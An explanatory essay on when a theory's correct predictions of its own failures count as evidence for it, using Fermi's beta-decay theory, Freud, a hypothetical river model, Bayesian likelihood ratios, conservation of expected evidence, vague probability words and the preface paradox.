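# When a framework's predictions of its own failures count as evidence for it

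## What it means for a framework to predict its own failures

A framework is any theory, model, method or school of thought that makes predictions and can be judged by them. Some frameworks also make predictions about themselves, called self-forecasts here, such as that they will go wrong, where or how often they will do so, or why people will refuse to believe them. When a self-forecast comes true, the framework's defenders often count the failure as evidence for it, and they are sometimes right.

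A clear example from physics is Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay, the radioactive process in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and a neutrino. The theory treats this as four particles meeting at a single point, and it works very well at low energies. At high energies, the same equations break the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. The theory therefore has to fail somewhere, and physicists can calculate a limit. *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009) puts it at about 620 GeV (a GeV is a unit of energy; a proton's mass is a little under one). The theory did fail, because the particles actually exchange another particle, the W boson, whose mass is about 80 GeV, rather than meeting at a point. Yet *Bottoms Up* (2022) presents Fermi's theory as a success, and notes that it "explicitly specifies the scale at which the theory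 breaks down".

Sigmund Freud claimed similar credit for psychoanalysis. In his 1914 history of the movement, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, he recalls telling the Vienna Neurological Society that neuroses have a sexual origin and being met with silence. He writes that the rejection did not trouble him because his principles explained it as "a necessary sequence". In his account, patients keep certain ideas out of awareness through emotional resistance. Healthy people must feel the same resistance when somebody else presents those ideas, and they find intellectual reasons for a rejection that is emotional at root. Freud adds that his critics used the same arguments as his patients.

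In both stories an apparent defeat becomes a point in the framework's favour, but the timing differs. Physicists can derive the limit of Fermi's theory before an experiment reaches it. Freud admits that he went to the lecture expecting interest and recognition from his colleagues, so on that occasion he drew the prediction from his theory only after the rejection.

### Five kinds of self-forecast

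A hypothetical computer model predicts the height of a river at a town bridge. Its builders could warn people about its failures in five ways.

They could write in the manual that some of the model's predictions will be wrong. This is a *general admission*, which gives no place, number or date.

People who build a river model could write that it fails once the river rises above four metres, because the water then spreads over fields that the model leaves out. That limit is a *boundary*, and Fermi's theory also has one. Some boundaries are unclear. Weatherall (2022), in *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?*, describes how physicists expect their theories to fail above some characteristic energy, then argues that no single quantity marks where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fails.

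The builders could state that the river will be outside the model's range on one day in a hundred. From this *rate*, a user can tell how many failures to expect over a year but not which days they will fall on.

A *case-by-case warning* identifies the days when a prediction is likely to be wrong. For example, the builders might announce this evening that tomorrow's prediction will probably be wrong because snow is melting upstream, where they have no gauge. This is harder than stating how often predictions fail, because the builders have to tell the bad days from the good ones in advance.

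Or they could predict that the engineers at the water authority will dismiss the model because it exposes years of their mistakes. This is a *forecast of rejection*. It is about people rather than the river, and its explanation makes anyone who disagrees look less credible. Boudry and Buekens's *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience* recounts an example from Freud. A patient dreamt of spending her holidays with a mother-in-law she despised, which seemed to contradict his rule that every dream fulfils a wish. Freud answered that she wished him to be wrong, and the dream fulfilled that wish. He then predicted that some readers of his book would have dreams of the same sort.

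### Core claims and the error model

Someone who calls the river model "valid" may mean that water moves the way the model describes. They are then judging the framework's *core claims*, which are its claims about the world. Or they may mean that the model is wrong about as often, and in about the same places, as its builders predicted. They are then judging its *error model*, the part of a framework that gives the size, frequency or location of its errors.

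When physicists call a theory "valid", they often have the error model in mind. They call a theory "effective" when it captures what matters in a limited range of conditions. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* describes such a theory as "intrinsically approximate" but with a well-defined domain of validity. "Valid" here means accurate enough within the stated range, so a valid theory can still give a false account of what is going on.

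Fermi's theory predicted its own failure. Its core claim, that four particles meet at a point, is false, but its error model was sound, though imprecise. Physicists get different limits for the theory depending on how strictly they apply the rule about probabilities: *Bottoms Up* gives about 300 GeV, and *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) gives about 875 GeV. The second paper adds that the theory stops giving meaningful predictions at a much lower energy, near the mass of the W boson. The calculation therefore gave only an upper limit on the energy at which the theory would fail. Even that limit depends on an approximation, since *High-energy behaviour of Fermi theory* (2025) finds that adding up all the corrections can, in some cases, remove the predicted breakdown.

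A framework's core claims can also be true while its error model is badly off. Suppose the river model's builders describe the movement of water exactly, but one of their gauges is badly placed, and the model misses on one day in ten when they predicted one in a hundred. A town that plans its flood defences around the predicted rate will be underprepared.

The accuracy of a prediction is least connected to the truth of the framework when the prediction is that people will reject the framework. Freud's expectation that readers would resist could be accurate even if everything he wrote about dreams was mistaken. Plenty of people with a false theory can predict quite reliably that experts will reject it.

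### How far a fulfilled forecast should move a belief

An accurate self-forecast may still support the core claims. The standard tool for working out whether it does, and by how much, is Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they should give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the framework is right, divided by its probability if a named rival is right.

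The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one claim divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone assigns a framework and its only rival a prior probability of 0.5 each. The framework's defenders have forecast a particular failure, which has a probability of 0.9 if the framework is right and 0.3 if the rival is right. When the failure happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so the odds in favor of the framework rise from 1:1 to 3:1 and its posterior probability is 0.75.

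Counting cases gives the same answer. If the framework is right in 100 of 200 such situations and the rival is right in the other 100, the failure occurs in 90 of the first 100 and 30 of the second, or 120 in all. The framework is right in 90 of those 120, or 0.75.

If the failure also has a probability of 0.9 under the rival view and the other numbers stay the same, the failure occurs 180 times and the framework is right in 90 of them. The posterior is 0.5, the same as the prior. The forecast is as confident and correct as before, but it doesn't support the framework over its rival, because anyone holding the rival view would have expected the same failure.

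The prior matters too. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 and accepts the original figures of 0.9 and 0.3 ends at 0.25. That is a real change of mind, and it still leaves the sceptic thinking the framework is probably wrong. (Had the failure not come, the same arithmetic would have lowered everyone's confidence.)

Freud's argument fails because it considers only how likely a hostile reception is if psychoanalysis is right. Hostility really is likely in that case, as Boudry and Buekens, who are severe critics, grant. If the unconscious is a trickster, they say, reading objections as resistance is natural and follows from the theory itself. But if psychoanalysis is wrong, and the neurologists of Vienna could tell, they would have rejected it too. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, perhaps below it. Freud also remarks that assertions which at first met only opposition have often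 won recognition later without any new proofs. That may be so, but it bears only on how often true ideas meet opposition. For it to support his theory, Freud would need to show that false ideas meet less.

Whether the discovery of the W boson supports Fermi's theory depends on which of the theory's claims is being tested. One is its error model, which says that the equations hold only at low energies and that something new must appear below about 620 GeV. The W boson is just the sort of thing this model leads one to expect, and it is very hard to reconcile with the rival view that the equations hold at every energy, so the likelihood ratio strongly favors the error model. But the W boson is also strong evidence against the theory's claim that four particles meet at a point.

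### When the forecast is that others will disagree

Philosophers have debated predictions of rejection in particular, mostly in the context of testimony, where one person has to decide how far to believe another. Endre Begby coined the term "evidential preemption" for cases where a speaker makes a claim and also warns that opponents will say otherwise. Begby argues that such a warning can make it rational to discount the opponents' testimony when it comes. The argument is partly Bayesian: the warning leads the listener to expect that testimony, and expected evidence changes beliefs less.

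Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The opponents' testimony does have little effect when it arrives, but only because the listener should already have lowered their confidence on hearing the warning. A report that an apparently sincere and informed person disagrees is evidence, whoever makes it. If learning of the disagreement should lower a listener's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6, it should do so when they hear the warning. Meeting the opponents later then adds almost nothing, and the total drop is the same as it would have been without the warning.

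One of Butzer's examples applies directly to self-forecasts. A person who knows nothing about constitutional law asks a passer-by about a Supreme Court decision. The passer-by gives an opinion and adds that others will say the opposite, and the next person does. Butzer argues that it would be absurd to ignore the second opinion, and even more absurd to trust the first speaker more for having predicted it. If the first speaker is a law professor, the listener may reasonably give that opinion more weight, but because of the listener's reasons for trusting professors, which would apply even without the prediction.

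Thomas Kelly had attacked Begby's view from another side. Two experts, Smith and Jones, each stand ready to warn against the other, and a coin toss decides whom the listener meets first. If warnings had the force Begby gives them, the listener's belief would hang on the coin. Butzer agrees that this would be irrational but thinks Kelly leans too much on the principle that the order of evidence makes no difference, which Begby doubts for evidence about other evidence. Begby's reply is to fall back on a narrower case, in which the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Butzer answers that the listener must still take account of Jones at the moment Smith mentions him, even if the effect is small. This seems right, and it leaves the warning with no force of its own. (Butzer ends by assuring readers that any defence Begby mounts will fail.)

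In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen is more willing to see some logic in the follower's position. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, so outsiders will deny the ghosts exist and call the group a cult. When outsiders do this, the followers dismiss the denials and, because the leader's prediction has come true, have "some reason to increase their trust" in the leader. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism.

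The likelihood ratio suggests that the correct prediction gives followers little reason to trust the leader more. Outsiders will deny that the ghosts exist whether or not they do, so the ratio is about 1. A follower who comes away with more trust has considered what to expect if the leader is right, but not what to expect if the leader made it all up. Nguyen's story is a convincing account of how people inside such a group come to feel more certain, but it gives nobody outside the group a reason to join.

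A further difficulty is that rival frameworks can make the same prediction. In *On Epistemic Black Holes*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2023) discuss belief systems built around hidden agents who deliberately sabotage any search for them. Such a system predicts that evidence for it will be missing, and even that evidence against it will turn up. Boudry and Hofhuis point out that alternatives then multiply, with no basis for choosing between them. If ghosts from Mars would explain why outsiders deny that the ghosts exist, ghosts from Venus would explain it equally well. So even someone convinced that hidden agents were at work could not use the fulfilled prediction to decide which ones.

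Whether a predicted failure counts as evidence for a framework therefore depends on how probable the failure would be if the framework were wrong. Defenders of a framework seldom mention this probability, and they are poorly placed to estimate it because they may find it hard to imagine the world without their framework. A reasonable outsider is someone who has not yet accepted the framework and who gives its rivals a fair hearing. When a framework correctly predicts its own failure, what must be true of the prediction for it to make that person more confident in the framework?

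## Predictions that are claimed as successes whichever way they turn out

An outsider can start by asking the framework's defenders what they would have said if the predicted failure had not happened. If they would have claimed a success in that case too, the success they do claim is no evidence for the framework. This follows in a few lines from the rules of probability.

### The proof

Call the framework H and the failure it predicts E. The failure either happens or doesn't, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

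P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

Write P(H|E) for the probability of H given that E happens. The probability that H and E are both true is P(H|E) multiplied by P(E), and the same goes for not-E. Putting these into the first line gives:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

The left side of the equation is the probability that a person gives the framework, H, today. The right side adds the two probabilities they could end up with, each multiplied by the chance of ending up with it. Since P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, the right side is an average, and an average can't be lower than both of the numbers being averaged. So if E would raise the probability of H above today's value, not-E must lower it, and the two can't both be evidence for H.

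In the earlier example, a failure with a probability of 0.9 under the framework and 0.3 under its rival raised the framework's probability from 0.5 to 0.75. If the failure doesn't happen, the framework's probability drops to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125. The failure has an overall probability of 0.6, so the weighted average of the two results is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which equals the prior. The drop is larger than the rise because it is less likely.

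The rule got its current name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), though statisticians already knew it as the law of total expectation. Yudkowsky points out that someone who is almost sure of a theory, and so almost sure of what they will see, can gain very little confidence in the theory when they see it and must lose a lot when they don't.

One reader of the essay objected that the equation describes a person's beliefs at a single moment, so it can't govern how those beliefs change with new evidence. People might have been 95% sure that all swans were white until someone reported a black one, and then their confidence collapsed. Yudkowsky answered that Bayes' rule connects the two moments, because the P(H|E) that a person holds today is the probability they should adopt tomorrow if they see E. The answer is right, but it means the proof applies only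 to people who keep the conditional probabilities they started with. Much hedging consists of deciding what E means after seeing it, and the equation doesn't constrain people who do that.

### Witches, saboteurs and the Gulf Stream

Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They said a woman's bad life showed her guilt, and so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They took her fear in prison as proof of guilt, but also her calm, because witches put on a bold front. If she ran away when she heard of the accusation, she was guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her there.

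Spee was unusually well placed to notice the problem because he had heard both the argument about fear and the argument about calm. Someone who followed a single trial would hear only one of them, and it might sound sensible. People who listen to a framework's defenders are mostly in the same position. They hear why a failure was to be expected, but seldom hear how the defenders would have explained the opposite result.

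Another of the essay's cases dates from the Second World War, when some Americans feared that Japanese Americans had formed a fifth column, a secret group of saboteurs. When no sabotage happened, they took this as a sign that the group was biding its time. A patient fifth column would stay quiet for a while, but quiet is even more likely if there is no fifth column. Suppose the fifth column has a prior probability of 0.2, and the chance of a few months without sabotage is 0.6 if it exists and 0.95 if it doesn't. A quiet few months is then weak evidence against the plot, lowering its probability from 0.2 to about 0.14, while sabotage would raise it to about 0.67. To count the quiet as evidence for the plot, someone would have to think sabotage more likely without saboteurs than with them, and therefore treat actual sabotage as evidence against the plot.

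A commenter on the essay thought defenders still had many ways to count opposite outcomes as evidence without contradicting themselves. In the commenter's simplified example, global warming makes Europe warmer unless it diverts the Gulf Stream, the ocean current that carries heat there, in which case Europe gets colder. Someone who says that a warmer Europe and a colder Europe are both evidence for global warming is being coherent if they mean warming with the current in place or cooling with it diverted. Without those conditions, the claim is nonsense. An inquisitor could likewise mean that a calm prisoner is guilty only when there is something suspicious about her calm. People often leave such conditions unspoken, so what sounds like a mistake in logic may only be shorthand.

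Yudkowsky replied that the extra details are legitimate if people can observe them and the speaker names them in advance. The Gulf Stream passes this test. Oceanographers can measure it, and including it gives four possible outcomes instead of two. Two of the four, a warmer Europe without the current and a colder Europe with it, would count against the hypothesis. The inquisitor's appeal to suspicious calm fails the test, because the only way to detect such calm is to ask the inquisitor, who already suspects the prisoner.

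### When opposite results can both be evidence

Defenders can therefore honestly count two opposite results as successes, as long as some third result would have counted against them. Suppose the builders of the river model say that its equations break down once the water is above four metres, so its prediction for the next big flood will be badly wrong, but they can't tell whether it will be too high or too low. A rival view is that the equations work fairly well at any height. An outsider gives each view a prior of 0.5.

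| Model's prediction for the flood | Probability if the builders are right | Probability if the rival is right | Probability afterwards that the builders are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: far too high | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| B: far too low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| C: about right | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

A and B each have an overall probability of 0.35, and C has 0.3. The average of the final column is 0.35 × 0.714 + 0.35 × 0.714 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5, so the rule holds. The builders can cite A as support while admitting that they would have cited B too. They would have been refuted if the model had got the flood right, so it would be unfair to compare them to Spee's inquisitors.

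(In practice they should give C a small probability, since a broken model can be right by luck. If they give it 0.1 and divide the rest equally between A and B, then A or B takes them to 0.69 and C to 0.14.)

All of this holds only if the rival view leads people to expect C. If the rival also predicted that the model would be badly wrong, with probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, neither result would be evidence for either view. Ruling out a further outcome that no one expects doesn't help either. The builders could say that their theory rules out the river running uphill, but every other theory of rivers does too, so seeing it run downhill would not support theirs over the others.

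### Ways of wording a forecast so that it can't fail

Defenders who don't want to risk a C can word their forecast so that no result counts against them. The wording either makes the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio equal or leaves one of them unspecified so that the defenders can fill it in later.

The crudest method is to predict both results. "The model may miss tomorrow's peak, or it may get it right" has a probability of 1 whatever one believes about rivers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody learns anything. Few people do this so openly, but it is harder to spot when two people each predict one of the results. An engineer warns on Monday that the model may miss the peak, a colleague reassures the town on Tuesday, and the organisation later quotes whichever of them was right.

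A prediction of failure gradually loses its value as evidence as the period it covers gets longer. Suppose the builders think the model fails badly on one day in a hundred, a rival thinks it is one day in a thousand, and each day is independent of the others. The chance of at least one bad failure in the next 100 days is 63% on the builders' view and about 10% on the rival's, a ratio of nearly 7. Over ten years the chances are practically 100% and 97%, and the ratio is barely above 1. A forecast that the model will fail "one day" is at least as weak as the ten-year forecast, and because it has no deadline, no one can tell the builders they were wrong, however long the model goes on working.

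A prediction can also depend on a condition that nobody can check. The builders might say that the model will be right as long as the soil upstream is normal, even though no one measures the soil. After a good prediction they conclude that the soil was normal, and after a bad one that it wasn't. An outsider can't work out how probable a good prediction was without knowing how often the soil is normal, and the builders haven't said. They could easily fix this by giving estimates. If the soil is normal on 80% of days, and the model is right on 95% of those days and 50% of the others, it should be right on 86% of days overall. The town can check that figure without measuring the soil.

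A failed prediction can be reinterpreted as a success without any preparation, as Freud did when he explained away his patient's dream about her mother-in-law. An interpreter who can choose the wish after hearing the dream will find one for nearly any dream, whether or not the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Freud wanted to count the dreams that fit his rule that dreams fulfill wishes as evidence for it, without counting this dream against it. But if the rule is strict enough for the other dreams to support it, this dream is evidence against it. If the rule is flexible enough to explain this dream, he has to give up the others as evidence.

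### How people read "possible" and "likely"

The most common hedge is a vague word such as "could", "may" or "possible", and researchers have measured how vague these words are. Intelligence agencies took an early interest in the problem. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay declassified by the CIA, describes an officer who briefs colleagues on a newly photographed airfield. The officer says the runway is 10,000 feet long, then adds that "it is possible" the country will make the airfield part of its system of strategic bases, which leaves the audience to guess how worried to be. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, recounts that Kent himself once meant about 65% by a "serious possibility", while his colleagues had understood anything from 20% to 80%. A survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable"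 and a few equivalents mean, and much disagreement about the rest.

Members of the public differ at least as much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients and other lay people, whose individual readings of "rare" ran from 0 to 80% and of "common" from 10 to 100%. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* analysed an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers of any phrase, although British officials define it as a 40 to 50% chance. Asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, people split almost evenly.

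Professional forecasters also disagree about what "likely" means. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland how many slopes in 100 would avalanche if their own warnings called this "likely". The answers ran from 8 to 64, and 10 of the 19 forecasters gave 50 or fewer. The format of the question may explain some of the low answers. Among the public, 54% put "likely" at 50 or below when they had to count slopes, against fewer than 20% when they gave a percentage or a degree of certainty. But all 19 forecasters answered the same question, so its format doesn't explain why their answers differed so much.

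These differences are large enough to reverse what a result means. Suppose the river model's builders write that a bad miss tomorrow is "possible", and a rival puts the chance at 30%. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 89% will count a miss as good evidence for the builders, with a likelihood ratio of about 3, while a reader who takes it to mean 17% will count the same miss as evidence against them, with a ratio just under 0.6.

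Unlike either reader, the builders can wait for the result before choosing a number. If the model misses, they say that they gave a clear warning, and at 89% the probability of their view rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it doesn't miss, they say that they only mentioned a possibility, and at 17% the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.54. Both results then seem to support them. The proof rules this out for anyone who keeps to one number, but a vague word lets the builders use two. "Could" is even more convenient, because read literally it excludes only a probability of zero.

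Most people who write "possible" are not planning to claim success whichever way the prediction turns out. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several surveys of the research which found that individuals tend to use such words fairly consistently, and that the large differences are between people. Other studies it cites find that the same person's reading shifts with the context. An honest forecaster may well have a definite probability in mind, but an outsider can't recover it from the word, and so can't tell that forecaster from one who plans to claim success either way.

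Several organisations have tried to solve the problem by defining the words officially, but their definitions don't quite agree. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60 to 90% for NATO. A bigger difficulty is that readers keep using their own definitions. The European Commission's rules for drug labels define a "rare" side effect as one with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, but Andreadis and colleagues found that lay people read "rare" as about 10% on average, at least a hundred times too high. Publishing a table of definitions doesn't help much either. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving people the climate panel's table reduced the mismatch only slightly.

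Readers understand probability words better when the numbers are next to them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that popped up under the mouse, made no substantial difference. Even 66% leaves a lot of misunderstanding, but numbers also help in judging a framework, because a forecaster who has written "possible (20–40%)" can't claim afterwards to have meant 89%. Giving a number still allows for either result, but it is an honest hedge because it settles beforehand how much each result will count.

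### Common misreadings of the rule

People who take the rule too far will accuse honest forecasters of hedging. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) describes several such errors, including some that Demski used to make.

Demski gives a counterexample to the view that nobody can predict which way their own confidence will move. In it, someone already mostly believes a universal law. They will probably see no exception today, and their confidence will go up a little. There is a small chance that they will see one, and then their confidence will collapse.

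Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the river model never misses by more than a metre, and thinks that if this is false there is a 40% chance of such a miss within the year. The chance of seeing one is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the year passes without a big miss, the engineer's confidence rises to about 97%, and if there is one, it drops to zero. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 95%, which is all the rule requires. So the engineer can be nearly certain of being more confident next year, and a framework whose defenders expect a long run of small successes may be sound.

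Another error comes from the slogan that a "yes" means nothing unless a "no" was possible. Demski argues that a "yes" requires only the possibility of silence to mean something. For example, if mathematicians derived a contradiction from the axioms of set theory, they would know that the axioms were inconsistent. No one would dismiss the contradiction just because the axioms, if consistent, can't be used to prove their own consistency.

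In terms of the equation, the balance is between observing E and not observing E, and failing to observe something is different from observing its opposite. Imagine that the river model has a warning light that comes on only when the software detects a broken gauge. No light ever comes on to announce that the gauges are fine. A dark panel is still weak evidence that they are, and it balances the strong evidence that the light would give. (If neither a "no" nor silence could lower a person's confidence, they would be conducting a no-lose investigation.)

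Demski applies the same reasoning to dreams, with less certainty. When he checks whether he is awake, he concludes that he is, and he almost never manages to check while asleep. He considers the check reliable even though he practically never concludes from it that he is dreaming. This is less convincing than the mathematical case because he admits that he sometimes dreams of waking up and is then quite sure, wrongly, that he is awake. The check's reliability depends on how well he can tell it apart from that feeling.

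Defenders choose which self-forecasts to publicise, so the ones they leave out matter too. They will mention the warnings that came true and may keep quiet about the others. Demski once believed that a listener should ignore everything a one-sided advocate says, but came to think that this throws away good evidence. He now recommends working out how convincing a case to expect from an advocate who picks the best of what they have, and then responding to how the actual case differs from that. If a leaflet lists five fulfilled warnings, a reader who expected the builders to find two should be impressed. But a reader who knows that the builders issue a warning every week, and expected twenty, should be disappointed even though all five were correct.

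The rule doesn't make every test equally useful either. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a ball that has a 50% chance of being under a certain cup. Lifting the cup changes that probability to 0 or 1. Nobody can change the average of those two outcomes, which is 0.5, but people can choose whether to lift the cup. Builders who give their forecast a date, a number and a condition that people can check are offering a similar test.

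## Why a general admission of error proves little

A general admission of error is the easiest self-forecast to make. It looks slightly odd coming from the builders of the river model, who stand behind each prediction while saying that some are false. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using books as their example. An author can sensibly admit to errors they can't identify, but the reason this is sensible also explains why readers learn so little from the admission.

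### The paradox of the preface

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, starts from the acknowledgements in academic books. Authors usually accept the blame for any remaining errors, and some say outright that there are errors. Makinson quotes a 1952 mathematics textbook in which R. L. Wilder says his colleagues are not to blame for the errors "to be found herein".

Suppose an author believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, which the author had believed just as firmly, so the author reasonably admits in the preface that this one contains mistakes too. These beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the admission is wrong. The author seems to be rational in holding beliefs they know to be inconsistent.

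Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even if the whole collection is not. He concedes the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set. It is hard to see which ones, since the author has no idea where the mistakes are, and dropping the admission would mean ignoring the errors found in the earlier books.

Henry Kyburg had already suggested another way out in 1961, using a lottery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, he considered the rule that people may believe anything with a high enough probability, say 99%. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, someone who follows this rule will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win. Kyburg kept the rule and gave up the principle that a person who rationally believes several things must also believe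 them all together. On this view, the author can believe each statement in the book without believing that the book is free of errors.

The encyclopedia raises the objection that philosophers often change people's minds by showing that a few plausible claims can't all be true, and this would stop working if inconsistency were acceptable. It suggests that Kyburg might reply that the size of the set matters. A theorem in *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) supports that reply. If each of k claims has a probability above 1 − ε, all of them together have a probability of at least 1 − kε. Two claims at 99% are therefore at least 98% likely to be true together, so someone who believes both can hardly dismiss a proof that they conflict. With 100 such claims, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Makinson's *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) similarly treats the step from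 separate claims to their conjunction as a "lossy" rule.

Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, tries to dissolve the paradox by looking at what authors write. They rarely say flatly that a book contains errors, but rather that there are "bound to be" some or that it "undoubtedly" has a few. Kim compares them to a physics student who says that surely quantum mechanics is false. The student can't name anything the theory gets wrong and is appealing to evidence that someone else might find one day. Kim argues that authors are in the same position and would not be rational to believe outright that their books contain errors, so their beliefs don't conflict.

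That describes most general admissions well, but it works less well as a solution, because an author whose last ten books all contained mistakes has evidence about the eleventh. Kim cites New and Ryan's argument that if such evidence is strong enough to justify the admission, the author may no longer be rational in believing each individual statement, though whether that follows depends on the numbers.

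### Two books with 300 claims

A careful historian writes a book containing 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so there is a 95% chance of at least one error. The historian should be very confident both of each claim and that the book contains a mistake. New and Ryan's worry doesn't arise here, because the near certainty of an error somewhere in the book leaves each claim 99% likely to be true.

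A careless historian writes a book of the same length in which each claim is only 90% likely to be true. The chance that this book has no errors is about 2 in 100 trillion.

Both historians write in their prefaces that some errors remain, and a reviewer then finds an error. The reviewer had a 95% chance of finding one in the careful book and an almost 100% chance in the careless one, so the likelihood ratio slightly favours carelessness. A reader who was 50% sure that their book was the careless one would now be 51% sure, so the author's reputation is very slightly worse even though the admission was correct.

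A number separates the books much better. The careful historian can expect about three errors (300 × 0.01), and the careless one about thirty.

| Errors in the whole book | Careful book | Careless book |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95% | almost 100% |
| One to five | 87% | less than 1 in 100 million |
| Twenty to forty | less than 1 in a billion | 96% |

If the careless historian copies the careful one and writes "about three errors", a thorough reviewer will find that the estimate is too low. Reviewers rarely check all 300 claims, but a random sample of 30 can help distinguish the two books. The chance of finding no errors in the sample is 74% for the careful book and 4% for the careless one, so a clean sample favours the careful book by about 17 to 1.

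These figures depend on the errors being independent, and in real books they often aren't. At the extreme, every claim might rest on a single archive that has a 1% chance of being a forgery. The expected number of errors is still three, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 300. Most books are somewhere in between, so even a careful author may have thirty errors because of one misprinted table. A forecast of "about three" should therefore come with a range and a warning about any source that many of the claims share.

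The careless historian could also write "about thirty errors" and be right. That would show that the historian knows roughly how many errors the book contains, but the book would still be the worse of the two. Readers also couldn't tell from a correct count whether the book's main argument is among the mistakes.

### When the admission includes itself

Futility Closet's *Non/Fiction* (2010) mentions a variation from the writer William Poundstone, in which the author writes in the preface, "At least one of the statements in this book is false." If the preface is part of the book, this sentence also refers to itself.

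Usually that does no harm, because a mistake in any of the chapters makes the sentence true. But if everything else in the book is correct, the sentence can't consistently be true or false. If it is false, the book contains a false statement, which makes the sentence true. If it is true, some statement in the book must be false, and this sentence is the only one left.

The careful historian therefore has a 5% chance of writing a paradox, while the careless one has practically none. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, argues that many ordinary remarks about truth carry this risk, because whether they are paradoxical depends on the facts as well as the wording. He repeats a story in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever told. Kripke points out that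 if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was paradoxical rather than simply false.

An author can avoid the problem by limiting the admission to "at least one statement in the chapters that follow". If those chapters contained no errors, the admission would be plainly false. With Poundstone's wording, even a reader who had verified every chapter couldn't show that the author was wrong to expect a mistake.

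### Whether candour is evidence of honesty

Kripke adds in a footnote that, on an ordinary understanding, Russell was asking whether Moore was sincere. An admission of error might likewise be evidence of the author's honesty, even if readers learn little about the book from it. But it is evidence of honesty only if honest authors make such admissions more often than dishonest ones.

Suppose 80% of honest authors admit to errors, but only 20% of dishonest authors do, because the rest are afraid of looking incompetent. A reader who starts out 50% sure that an author is honest should become 80% sure after seeing the admission. If the admission becomes a convention, so that 98% of honest authors and 95% of dishonest ones include it, the same reader should only move to about 51%. The reader would learn more from its absence, which should lower the probability to about 29%.

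Admitting error in a preface seems to have become more of a convention. In 1965 Makinson called accepting responsibility for errors "a social ritual" but thought that admitting to them was often sincere. In 1999, in a passage that Kim quotes, Hawthorne and Bovens called the whole formula, including the admission that "there are bound to be some" errors, "the usual disclaimer". An author who withdraws a specific claim that the argument depends on gives up more than one who repeats this formula, and fewer dishonest authors will want to do the same.

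Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested how readers respond to such admissions by having 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist. In some versions he said he now doubted one of his past studies because it had weaknesses, and in others he said it had no weaknesses and he had no doubts about it. The versions also varied in whether he said he would adopt many, some or none of the reforms under discussion in his field, such as sharing data openly. Admitting doubts raised readers' ratings of his integrity and benevolence by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, but had no significant effect on how expert he seemed or how credible they expected his future research to be.

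That experiment couldn't show whether the admission had gained him trust or the denial had lost it, so Altenmüller and colleagues ran another with a group of readers who saw neither. Among the 288 people whose answers they analysed, average ratings for integrity and benevolence were 4.23 when the researcher denied having doubts, 4.79 when he didn't mention any and 5.00 when he admitted them. The denial lowered ratings, but the difference between admitting doubts and not mentioning them wasn't statistically significant. The other measures followed the same pattern.

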